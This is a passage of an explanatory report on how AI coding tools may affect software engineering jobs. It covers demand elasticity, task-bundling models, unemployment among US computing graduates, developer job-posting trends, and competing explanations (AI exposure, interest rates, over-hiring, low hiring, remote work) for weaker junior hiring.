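Bessen's rule assumes that extra sales mean extra work for people, but agents may do some of that work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market where companies can fill jobs with AI. When e is 1.5, unemployment rises 7.2 percentage points, although the rule predicts job growth. Companies dismiss people, but most of those people find work again, and reduced hiring accounts for 13 of the roughly 22 jobs lost in each run of the simulation. When e is 4 or 8, companies expand enough to use both AI and people, and unemployment rises by less than a percentage point. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in both cases.

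An elasticity above 1 may not be enough to prevent a fall in human employment. In the first worked example, an elasticity of 1.5 raised the amount of work by 21 per cent. If agents took a third of that larger total, and cost as much as the engineers they replaced, human employment would end up 19 per cent lower than at the start. Keeping it level would require an elasticity just over 2, close to the crude figure of 2.2, which is probably too high. Cheaper agents would lower the price of software further, so the required elasticity would be slightly lower.

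If AI could do all the work, demand for software would no longer help engineers. Complete automation has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared mainly because of automation. But in 2019 he limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace people entirely in many more occupations. In an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, described by 80,000 Hours, wages rise tenfold and then collapse when AI can do every task. If people remain necessary for even 1 per cent of tasks, wages keep rising.

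### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Whether people still have jobs in software depends partly on how hard it is to separate the tasks in an engineer's job. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas explains a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's output is the qualities of its tasks multiplied together. One badly done task can therefore ruin the entire output, as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

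Suppose an engineer divides a 40-hour week equally among requirements, design, coding and review, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. If output is the product of the four qualities, it is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. If an agent takes over the coding, the engineer can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three, which multiply to about 2,370. The agent's code then needs a quality of only 4.2, compared with the engineer's 10, to match the old output. If the agent's code is better than that, the engineer is more productive than before, and usually better paid. The model overstates the value of weak agents, since real code of that quality might take hours to repair.

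Demirer and colleagues found evidence of such dependence between tasks. They estimated an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. At that level, if AI's output became 10 per cent cheaper relative to human work, companies would use only about 2.5 per cent more of it for each hour of human work.

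Imas adds that companies have more reason to automate a job with few tasks, since automating the last task saves a whole salary. A commenter on his essay concluded that workers in jobs with many tasks would become steadily more valuable as AI took over more of those tasks, then abruptly lose their jobs when it could do the last one.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs by how hard they are to split up. In a weak bundle, a company can give one task to AI and hire someone for the rest, so the job narrows, and employment falls if demand is inelastic. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be separated, so AI makes the worker better at the job without replacing them. In a talk for Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano gave three reasons why tasks stay together: workers may have to coordinate them closely, use what they learn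 from one task in another, or answer for a result that can't be divided.

Much of software engineering fits that description. The engineer who asked the hospital's receptionists about late cancellations knows what to look for when reviewing the agent's code. If patients then lose their slots, the hospital may not be able to tell whether the instructions or the code caused the problem, so it makes sense for one person to be responsible for both. The tasks of computer programmers, who mainly turn other people's designs into code, are much less tightly bundled. Their occupation was already shrinking, and paid less than software development, long before coding agents arrived.

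A strong bundle may protect only the senior engineer. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that bundling can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, an experienced engineer can give routine coding to an agent instead of a junior, while keeping the design work and the responsibility.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that there is little direct evidence yet on how AI changes the mix of tasks within real projects. Job advertisements offer indirect evidence. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) scored 9.4 million American job postings from all industries, dated January 2021 to June 2025, by how many of their tasks AI could speed up. The average score rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From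 the third quarter of 2023 onwards, 52 per cent of the decline came from employers shifting towards jobs less exposed to AI, and 39 per cent came from employers rewriting the tasks within similar jobs. The shift in hiring accounted for most of the change in senior jobs, while junior jobs changed in both ways. Beginners may therefore find fewer of the usual openings, and different duties in those that remain.

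## How are computing graduates doing in the job market?

Recent American computing graduates are more likely than other graduates to be out of work. Those with jobs mostly work in roles that require a degree, and they earn about 50% more than the typical young graduate. Employers now aim a smaller share of developer vacancies at beginners, and the recovery in vacancies since early 2025 has mainly helped senior engineers.

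### Unemployment, underemployment and pay

The most widely quoted figures come from the New York Fed (2026), a regional bank in the US central banking system, which publishes a table of outcomes by college major each year. The February 2026 edition uses 2024 data from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. Its unemployment and underemployment rates cover graduates aged 22 to 27 who are no longer studying. Graduates count as underemployed if fewer than half the people in their occupation say it requires a bachelor's degree.

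Techstrong.it, a technology news site, reproduced the figures in the first three columns below. The last column is the share of graduates who have jobs multiplied by the share of those jobs that are graduate-level.

| Major | Unemployed | Underemployed | Median early-career pay | In a graduate-level job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7.0% | 19.1% | $87,000 | 75% |
| Computer engineering | 7.8% | 15.8% | $90,000 | 78% |
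| Philosophy | 5.1% | 47.1% | $52,000 | 50% |
| All majors | 4.2% | 39.4% | $58,000 | 58% |

Of the 73 majors, only anthropology had a higher unemployment rate than computer engineering, at 7.9 per cent, and computer science came fifth (Ngo, 2026, *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*). Mid-career pay (ages 35 to 45) was $120,000 for computer science graduates and $131,000 for computer engineering graduates (VnExpress, *US's computer engineering grads post second-highest unemployment rate*). Most of these graduates finished their degrees between about 2001 and 2011, before the campaigns to teach everyone to code, so their pay is a weak guide to what today's students will earn at 40.

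The 7.0 per cent unemployment rate for computer science was 2.8 percentage points above the table's average of 4.2 per cent. News reports often compare it instead with the rate for all recent graduates, which the New York Fed put at about 5.7 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. That figure comes from a different survey and a later year, and using it makes the gap look about half as large.

Unemployment among computing graduates has been rising. In the previous edition of the table, which used 2023 data, the rate was 6.1 per cent for computer science, 7.5 per cent for computer engineering and 3.6 per cent for all majors. Catherine Morris, of Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, found that unemployment among young computer science graduates rose from 4.3 per cent in 2013–15 to 7.2 per cent in 2021–23. Georgetown's rate for all majors is also higher than the Fed's,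 at 5.3 per cent in 2021–23, so its figures are more useful for the trend than for the level.

*As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026), an Associated Press story from September 2026, put the combined unemployment rate for computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1 per cent. The figure probably describes an earlier period. It falls between the Fed's two rates, and the story's count of recent graduates is for 2024, so both analyses probably use the same survey.

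There were about 362,000 recent graduates in the two majors, three times as many as a decade earlier. Their unemployment rate was 7.1 per cent, so roughly 25,000 were looking for work, compared with perhaps 5,000 ten years before. But the number with jobs also nearly tripled, so most of the extra graduates found work, though not always as developers.

More recent figures exist only for graduates as a whole. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that their unemployment rate fell to 5.2 per cent in the New York Fed's November 2026 update, while underemployment was 42.5 per cent. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Recent graduates have had a higher unemployment rate than all workers since October 2018, according to Mark Skinner of the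 nonprofit SSTI.

### Why unemployment alone misleads

Unemployment figures count a philosophy graduate working in a café as employed, but not a computer science graduate who spends four months holding out for a developer job. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the job site Glassdoor, told Business Insider that many computing graduates wait because technology pays so much more than other industries. An unusually high share of philosophy graduates also go on to further study, according to Techstrong.it, and the Fed leaves out anyone still enrolled.

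A longer job search can make financial sense for computer science graduates. A graduate who searches for six months longer than average gives up about $43,500 at the median salary. That salary is $29,000 a year higher than the median for all majors, so the graduate would make up the loss in about 18 months. This assumes that the search succeeds, and that the higher pay comes from the degree rather than from the kind of student who chooses it.

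Several majors have low unemployment but also low pay or high underemployment. Morris lists criminal justice as having low unemployment and low pay, and CBS News' *These college majors have the highest earning potential and lowest unemployment rates* reports that nearly 66 per cent of recent criminal justice graduates are underemployed. Many police forces hire people without degrees, which may explain some of this underemployment. Education majors are among the least likely to be unemployed but have some of the lowest pay, as Wally Boston's *Earnings, Underemployment, and Unemployment Rates for Recent College Graduates* shows. In 17 majors, more than half of recent graduates are underemployed.

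In the 2016 paper on which the Fed's figures build, Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz found that underemployment is often temporary, but that a graduate's first job can affect the rest of their career. Computing's low underemployment rate, one of its main advantages, therefore matters beyond the first few years.

Some other majors offer good pay with less risk of unemployment. Morris lists nursing, accounting, finance and many branches of engineering as having low unemployment and high earnings, and puts computer science and economics among those with high unemployment and high earnings. Encoura's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* used the 2023 data to score 70 fields on unemployment, underemployment and early pay, each out of ten, with higher scores being better. Computer science scored 2 on unemployment and 10 on the other two, for a total of 22 out of 30. Mechanical, chemical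 and civil engineering scored 28, nursing 27 and anthropology 3. Weighting the three measures equally is arbitrary, but a student just as happy in mechanical engineering would have faced less risk of unemployment there for similar pay.

### How reliable is the table?

The table's best-known critic is the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank. EIG's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* re-examined the edition based on 2023 data. The census survey is large, but it includes few people aged 22 to 27 who have left education and studied a given subject. For computer engineering, the published unemployment rate was 7.5 per cent, and EIG calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 11 per cent. The interval was 2 to 12 per cent for physics and 0 to 13 per cent for public policy.

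With margins of error that wide, the rankings mean little. The difference between anthropology's 7.9 per cent unemployment and computer engineering's 7.8 is not meaningful. The headline that philosophers are more employable than programmers is also unreliable, because philosophy's published rate jumped from 3.2 to 5.1 per cent in a single year, probably partly by chance.

The criticism is weaker against the broader claim that computing graduates have above-average unemployment. Computer science is a much larger major than computer engineering, so the Associated Press's combined rate of 7.1 per cent is close to the 7.0 per cent for computer science alone. If computer science has about seven times as many graduates, its margin of error would be about 1.3 points, compared with 3.5 for computer engineering. Its true rate would be between 5.7 and 8.3 per cent, still above the 4.2 per cent average.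 Georgetown's figures, which pool three years of data, also put computer science well above average. The evidence for computer engineering alone is much weaker.

EIG also objected to the unemployment rate itself, because it leaves out people who have given up looking. Fairlie and Wu found that counting everyone who says they want a job would add nearly two percentage points to the rate for recent graduates in general. EIG preferred the share of all graduates who have a job. For computing graduates aged 22 to 27, that share was 90 per cent in 2023, more than a percentage point lower than in 2022 but well above its level throughout the decade before the pandemic. This measure counts baristas as well as developers, though the low underemployment rate implies that few of these graduates were baristas.

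EIG's reassurance is now out of date. It expected prospects to have worsened after 2023, and unemployment among computer science graduates rose by almost a percentage point in the next year's data. Gioino (2026) reports in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* that graduates in the fields most exposed to AI have been settling for lower-paid service work. If that is happening in computing, underemployment should rise in the next edition of the table, due in about February 2027.

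EIG found that the number of graduates aged 22 to 27 in computing occupations was flat for much of 2023 and 2024 and may then have started growing again. But over the five years after the pandemic began, that number grew four times as fast as employment among young graduates generally. Only about 30 per cent of workers in computing occupations have a computing degree, so this growth could have gone largely to people who studied something else. Computing graduates have fewer obvious alternatives to these occupations. NOTUS's *Which College Majors Have the Best (and Worst) Career Paths?* lists computer science, along with nursing and accounting, among the majors that lead most clearly to one occupation.

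### Job postings by experience

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and Girls Who Code analysed tens of millions of American job postings for the report *Computer Science Still Matters*. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the report's main results for software developers.

| Software developer postings | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
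| Share asking for two years' experience or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
| Share asking for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Median advertised pay, entry-level | About $95,000 | $114,000 |
| Median advertised pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 |

Beginners could apply for about one posting in five in 2022 and one in seven in 2026. Postings for people with ten years' experience overtook those for beginners in early 2023. Postings for people with experience in between made up 70 per cent of the total in both years, so the share for the most experienced grew by as much as the share for beginners fell.

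Fortune's summary of the article says that postings for beginners "fell 27%", but that is the fall in their share. The number of entry-level postings has dropped by nearly 30 per cent since ChatGPT's release, according to the report. Total developer employment has kept growing since 2023, but payroll data show falling employment among the youngest workers in software.

Advertised pay rose 20 per cent for entry-level jobs and 26 per cent for senior jobs over the four years, without adjusting for inflation, and the gap between them widened from $42,000 to $59,000. Entry-level pay peaked at about $118,000 in late 2025 and has since slipped. Its earlier rise doesn't necessarily mean that demand for beginners grew, because the median would also rise if employers stopped advertising their lowest-paid beginner jobs first. Advertised pay is well above the $87,000 that young computer science graduates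 typically earn, partly because many of them work in jobs other than software development.

Girls Who Code aims to get more girls into computing, so it had little reason to exaggerate the decline in beginner jobs. It concludes, more hopefully, that computing skills are becoming useful in more occupations. The stated requirements may exceed what the jobs need, since an employer with hundreds of applicants can ask for extra experience. Nicholas Mattei, who teaches computer science at Tulane University, told the Associated Press that companies now want new graduates to start in something like a middle-management role.

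### The recovery on Indeed

In late February 2026, software developer postings on Indeed were 29 per cent below their level on 1 February 2020, according to *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, in the St Louis Fed's FRED database. By June, developer postings were about 27 per cent below their February 2020 level, and postings for all jobs were 1 per cent above theirs. Developer postings had by then been recovering for more than a year, while postings for all jobs fell 7 per cent over that time.

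Fortune (2026) reported that postings in April 2026 were 14 per cent higher than a year earlier. They would need to rise another 38 per cent from June's level to return to their pre-pandemic level. At 14 per cent a year, that would take until about the end of 2028.

Beginners have benefited little from the rise in job postings. Senior roles made up 71 per cent of the increase in the year to May 2026. If total postings rose by about 14 per cent, senior roles contributed about 10 percentage points of that and all other roles, including mid-level ones, only 4. Jobs with AI in the title, some of which are also senior roles, made up 37 per cent of the increase. More than 47 per cent of developer postings now mention AI somewhere, but this is a looser measure because an employer can add a line about AI tools to an otherwise unchanged job.

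### Who is hiring graduates

Universities told the Associated Press that most of their computing graduates eventually find work, but increasingly at smaller businesses that want help using AI rather than at the technology giants. Jack Zemke sent out hundreds of applications before graduating from Tulane, and most received no reply. A civil engineering firm then hired him after he talked about an AI search tool he had helped build for a group project, and a year later he moved to an AI start-up. Georgia Tech staff now approach a wider range of industries when recruiting companies for computing job fairs, and a forestry company called them to ask for help with AI.

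*Top Tech Entry Jobs are Data Analysts and Software Engineers* (O'Bannon, 2026) names those two as the leading entry-level technology roles. A graduate may still work as a software engineer at a forestry company, but would probably have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from than at Microsoft.

Pay is still high for computing graduates who find work in the field. Employers surveyed by the National Association of Colleges and Employers expected to pay computer science graduates in the class of 2026 an average of $81,535, the highest average starting salary for any bachelor's degree. Georgia Tech has tried to make its students easier to hire by asking AT&T what it needed and training them for a month before their internships there.

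The shift to smaller employers is harder on international students, who enrol in computing in large numbers. They generally need an employer to sponsor an H-1B work visa to stay in the United States. Samir Khuller, who chairs Northwestern University's computer science department, said many of the smaller companies lack staff who know how to sponsor a visa. The Trump administration is also seeking to raise the visa fee to more than $100,000. Collins Kibet, a Kenyan graduate of Southern New Hampshire University, said interviewers went quiet when they learned he needed a visa. He has since started his own software company.

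### Outside the United States

Software hiring has also picked up in other rich countries. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of all job postings rose between January 2025 and June 2026 in most of the large developed economies it studied, but not in Germany or France. The rise was more consistent in English-speaking countries.

A rising share may not mean many more jobs in Britain. In February 2026, total postings there were lower, relative to their pre-pandemic level, than in any of the six other European countries in Indeed Hiring Lab's *Hiring Lab Chartbook Global Labor Market Workforce Trends* (2026). The figures also cover vacancies at every level of experience, so they don't measure how many British computing graduates are out of work.

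Indeed's comparison of developed economies leaves out India. The New York Fed's rates are a poor substitute for figures on Indian or British graduates, because they depend on American hiring and on what American workers say their jobs require. A student in Delhi or Manchester can't assume that three in four local computing graduates find graduate-level work.

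## Is AI the reason fewer beginners are hired?

AI is probably one reason, and a more important one since 2024, but nobody has measured its share. Since late 2022, employers have hired fewer young workers in the occupations where AI can do the most, including software development, while employment of experienced people in those occupations has held up. Over the same years, interest rates rose, technology companies recovered from a hiring spree, employers in general became slower to hire, and remote work stayed far more common than before the pandemic. A student starting a degree now needs to know which of these causes matters most, because employers may be hiring freely again by 2030, but AI is unlikely to get worse at writing code.

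### A gap among the youngest workers

The most influential evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a paper by three Stanford economists (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The records include the age, job title and base pay of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

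The economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how much of each task language models could do. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, forklift drivers and plumbers, and the most exposed includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and computer programmers. The economists then compared employment in June 2026 and November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

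Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 per cent between 2022 and June 2026 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and rose about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. The study's headline figure of 19 per cent is how far the exposed occupations fell behind the rest. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed group would have ended with 89 and the other with 110, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110.

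The 19 per cent gap is not the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed, because nearly half of it comes from growth in other occupations. A graduate who can't find work in customer service and becomes a home health aide lowers employment in the exposed occupations and raises it in the others, so that person is counted twice in the gap. The exposed occupations employed about 57 per cent of 22 to 25 year-olds in 2022, and their losses cut the group's total employment by about 6 per cent. Growth in other occupations offset most of that, so the total fell 1.9 per cent.

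Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10 per cent, similar to their age group's growth in less exposed occupations. Employment at these firms rose about 6 per cent across all ages and occupations, and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. The economists use experienced workers as a check, because a slump that hit a whole occupation should have hurt them too.

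The study's appendix charts software developers separately. Employment fell sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fell modestly in the next-youngest groups and grew among the rest, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the study's main results every month. The government's monthly household survey is little help in checking this, because it reaches only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25 a month, so one respondent more or fewer would change the estimate by 2 to 4 per cent.

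The 19 per cent is also not specific to developers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out every computing occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths hardly changed, falling from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. Young people in customer service and office work are in a similar position to young developers.

The headline figure has also changed with each revision, partly because the method changed. The first version, in August 2025, led with a relative decline of 13 per cent, and a later one with 16 per cent. Both figures came from regressions that adjusted for changes at each firm. The current version leads with the simple ratio, which needs no statistical model. The shortfall by that measure was already 15 per cent in July 2025 and grew by 4 percentage points over the next eleven months.

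### How the gap opened

Companies created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. For each age and exposure group, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted the people who joined a firm over twelve months and the people who left, and divided each count by the group's size a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at every age. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their employer, and their separation rate dropped no less than that of young workers in the least exposed ones. A wave of dismissals would have pushed it up. The two groups' hiring rates diverged after 2022.

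A company's count of workers aged 22 to 25 can fall quickly without layoffs, because it falls whenever the company hires fewer graduates than it has workers turning 26. By June 2026, about nine in ten of the people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26, so the study mostly compares two different sets of people. The risk for students is therefore more that they won't get a first job than that they will lose it.

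The type of AI use seems to matter as well. Anthropic publishes data on the work tasks people bring to its Claude models, sorted by type of use. Formatting a document counts as automation, because Claude does the whole task. Explaining a concept or checking a query that the user wrote counts as complementing the worker. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10 per cent lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 per cent lower for those aged 26 to 30. The effect kept shrinking with age. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with growth of about 2 per cent for workers aged 41 to 49.

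This age pattern is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, since neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce it. But the study classifies AI use crudely. If a junior developer pastes in a faulty program with its error message and asks Claude to fix it, that counts as automation, even if the tool has made the developer more productive.

The economists attribute the age pattern to AI replacing codified knowledge, which beginners bring from college, while complementing tacit knowledge, which senior workers gain on the job. To test this, they had an OpenAI model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much they rely on each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

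The finding about tacit knowledge holds when the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, but the finding about codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant. The scores also depend on the instructions given to the model, which listed programming as an example of codified knowledge. Much of a working engineer's skill is tacit, so "codified" describes a beginner's coding exercises better than the whole job.

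Young workers' base pay changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay at technology companies. For a time after ChatGPT's release, though, young developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers', possibly because companies had cut back most on their lower-paid engineers.

### Testing the gap

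Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran regressions to see whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms in the data since 2018. The confidence intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Other factors taken into account | Gap in percentage points | 95 per cent confidence interval |
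|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

**Education.** Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates in general, such as the pandemic's damage to their schooling. The economists reply that AI itself may affect graduates more, because it is best at the codified knowledge that colleges teach. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. So they treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also found that exposed occupations fell behind among jobs where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, which poorer college teaching can't explain.

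The data can't easily settle the argument. The fifth of occupations least exposed to AI includes no close counterpart to software developers, because none of those occupations has more than 35 per cent graduates. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant, but its interval runs from −19 to +3 points, which is compatible with both no gap and the full 18-point gap.

**The years before ChatGPT.** Young workers in occupations exposed to AI were already losing ground when ChatGPT arrived. They had done better than their peers during the pandemic, and by mid-2020 they were about 13 points ahead of their relative position in 2018 and 2019. They have since lost about 30 points. By about November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, they were back where they had started, and they are now about 17 points below that. The economists argue that a simple return to normal would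 have stopped at the old level. But the decline began two years before ChatGPT, and whatever caused it may have continued after ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accepted part of this criticism in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They reported that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 once they adjust for changes at each firm, and that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier falls. A start in 2024 fits the timing of the technology better, because ChatGPT was released only in November 2022 and most companies would have needed time to adopt such tools and change their hiring plans.

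**Differences between firms.** That adjustment compares exposed and unexposed workers at the same firm in the same month, so a firm's general troubles can't distort the result. Its results are less reassuring than in the first version. After the economists improved how they matched job titles to occupations, the original test's estimated fall for the most exposed fifth, which includes software developers, shrank from 11.7 log points (roughly percent) to 5.3, which is not statistically significant. For the next most exposed fifth, the fall grew from 10.5 to 12.8 and is still significant. With looser rules about which firms to include, both falls are significant, at 6.8 and 11.3.

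**National data.** The gap is also much smaller in the government's American Community Survey. From 2022 to 2024 it was 2.2 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. Part of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights responses; without the weights, the survey's gap is 4.7 points. ADP's clients in the study are also larger than the typical American firm, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small companies outside the sample. Universities do report that more of their computing graduates now go to smaller employers.

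However, the two sources agree on the industries that matter most for computing. In professional services, information and finance combined, the gap is 21 points in the government survey and 23 in the ADP payroll data, although the survey's interval is wide, at 7 to 35 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers did better than unexposed ones in the survey and slightly worse in the ADP data. The study's national figure may therefore be too high, and its results for the industries that hire most developers about right.

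In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap.

### Interest rates

In *Looking for the Ladder* (January 2026), the best-known case against the AI explanation, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that the timing is wrong. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and occupations exposed to AI were already in relative decline by then. Both authors are economists at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in it not being blamed for unemployment. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check their argument but doesn't refute it, and the Stanford team's own results support them on the timing up to 2023.

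Brynjolfsson and colleagues also followed the suggestion to test interest rates directly, using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates, but AI can do little of the work. Accounting for interest rates narrowed the gap only from 17.9 points to 17.8. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

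This test is less reliable for software because its estimates of sensitivity to interest rates come from before 2020, mostly reflect industries that make goods, and do not distinguish young workers from old. Higher rates hurt software differently, by reducing investment in young companies, and job advertisements for developers were falling steeply months before ChatGPT appeared. Interest rates are therefore a good explanation of the drop in 2022 and 2023, but a poor one for the years since, when rates have come down and beginners have benefited little from the recovery in vacancies.

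### Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022

Technology companies may have needed fewer new workers because they had hired so many after the pandemic. Industry figures fit this explanation. *Class of 2026*, a series on young graduates from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that employment in the information sector, which includes software publishers, fell 8.5 per cent between 2023 and 2026. It was only 2 per cent below its 2019 level, so most of the fall reversed earlier growth. Employment in high-technology industries as a whole rose sharply in the early 2020s and has fallen 0.7 per cent since 2023.

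The Stanford economists respond that the gap shrank only from 19 points to 17 when they left out technology firms. They give the same response about the American tax change that raised the cost of software development in 2022. This works for young workers in general, since a glut of programmers can't explain a fall in customer service jobs. But data that leaves out developers can't show why companies stopped hiring young developers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the steep fall for that group had several causes.

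Employment of experienced developers at ADP's clients has grown since 2022. This is better evidence against the over-hiring explanation, because a company with too many engineers would be expected to slow hiring at every level. Over-hiring could still have hurt beginners most if companies stopped recruiting on campuses but kept replacing senior staff who left. That becomes less plausible each year, because someone hired straight from college in 2021 now has five years' experience, and companies would normally have needed new juniors by now.

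Regional differences fit both explanations. The fall for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI was steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19 per cent, as an AI explanation would predict. But it was also steeper in the West, at 21 per cent, than in the Midwest or South, at 9 and 7 per cent, and the West includes Silicon Valley and Seattle, where the technology boom was largest.

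### An economy that hires few people

American employers have been hiring fewer people of every kind. In the year to May 2022, they hired 4.4 workers a month for every 100 jobs. In the year to March 2026, they hired 3.3, about the same as in 2013 and 2014, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Workers are also staying in their jobs, which leaves fewer openings. The monthly rate fell again in April 2026, from 3.5 to 3.2, as employers dealt with the uncertainty of the war with Iran, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*.

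A hiring freeze like this harms beginners most because they don't yet have jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo was still making this case in June 2026 and asking where the AI jobs crisis was. The Economic Policy Institute found that hiring has fallen in nearly every industry, but less in those that employ many young graduates than in the economy overall. Leisure and hospitality, which AI hardly affects, had the largest drop. The information sector employs only 2.3 per cent of young graduates, so its troubles can't explain why young graduates are struggling to find work.

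That argument is convincing for young graduates as a whole but less so for developers, because it compares industries, while AI exposure varies by occupation. A hospital employs nurses, billing clerks and programmers, and its overall hiring rate hides any difference between them. The institute's figures also don't separate workers by age. A general hiring freeze would explain why beginners everywhere struggle, but not why those in occupations exposed to AI have fallen so far behind other beginners.

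Low hiring could explain that difference, because exposed jobs more often require a degree. People tend to enter them at 22 or later, so a hiring freeze would cut the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in them more than in jobs that people start at 18. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that rarely require a degree. Low hiring therefore seems to add to young developers' difficulties without accounting for all of them. It is also the explanation most likely to fade when the economy picks up.

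### Remote work

Managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, on the New York Fed's research blog, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) argue that this made companies reluctant to hire inexperienced people for remote teams. They compared occupations that people can do from home, such as software engineering, with those they can't, such as mechanical engineering. Between 2017–19 and 2022–24, unemployment among young graduates in the remote-friendly occupations rose by almost a percentage point, while older workers' unemployment fell slightly. In the other occupations, young graduates' disadvantage grew in 2020 but soon returned to normal.

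From this they calculated that remote work explains 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose modestly, from an average of 3.1 per cent in 2017–19 to 3.7 per cent in 2022–25, so remote work would account for roughly 0.4 percentage points. When the New York Fed announced the research, it gave figures showing a larger increase among graduates aged 22 to 27, from 3.6 per cent in March 2019 to 5.6 per cent in March 2026. The 64 per cent does not apply to that increase, which covers a narrower age group and runs to a later date.

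Evidence from a Fortune 500 firm makes the mechanism believable. People who sat near their colleagues received more feedback, and young workers lost the most when they were apart. The firm hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and more once they reopened, but it kept choosing experienced people for teams spread across several places. A commenter on the post objected that the findings might not apply to other professions because the employees were software engineers at an online retailer, but that makes the findings more relevant to someone considering a software career.

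Emanuel and two co-authors think AI has been a minor cause so far, but accept that it may matter more in future. Young graduates' unemployment rose before AI spread. When the economists held AI exposure constant, differences between younger and older workers remained, both in jobs that people can do from home and in jobs that they can't. Their explanation would better fit a gap that opened in 2020 and then held steady, but the gap in the payroll data has kept widening.

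Researchers who analyzed AI exposure and remote work together disagree about which is linked to weaker junior hiring. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could with ADP's data and got the reverse. They found that by 2025 the junior share of new hires had fallen 1.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI exposure, and remote work no longer had a negative effect.

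The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they mostly affect the same jobs. Only two of the occupations that people can do from home are in the fifth least exposed to AI, and few of the occupations that people can't do from home are in the most exposed fifth. The Stanford economists found that young workers in more exposed occupations fell behind even among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, so remote work can't be the whole explanation. Software development ranks high on both scales, and comparing occupations can't show which has hurt its beginners more. Comparing companies that adopted AI with similar companies that did not is more promising, although the companies that adopt it may differ in other ways.

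## What happens to hiring when a company adopts an AI coding tool?

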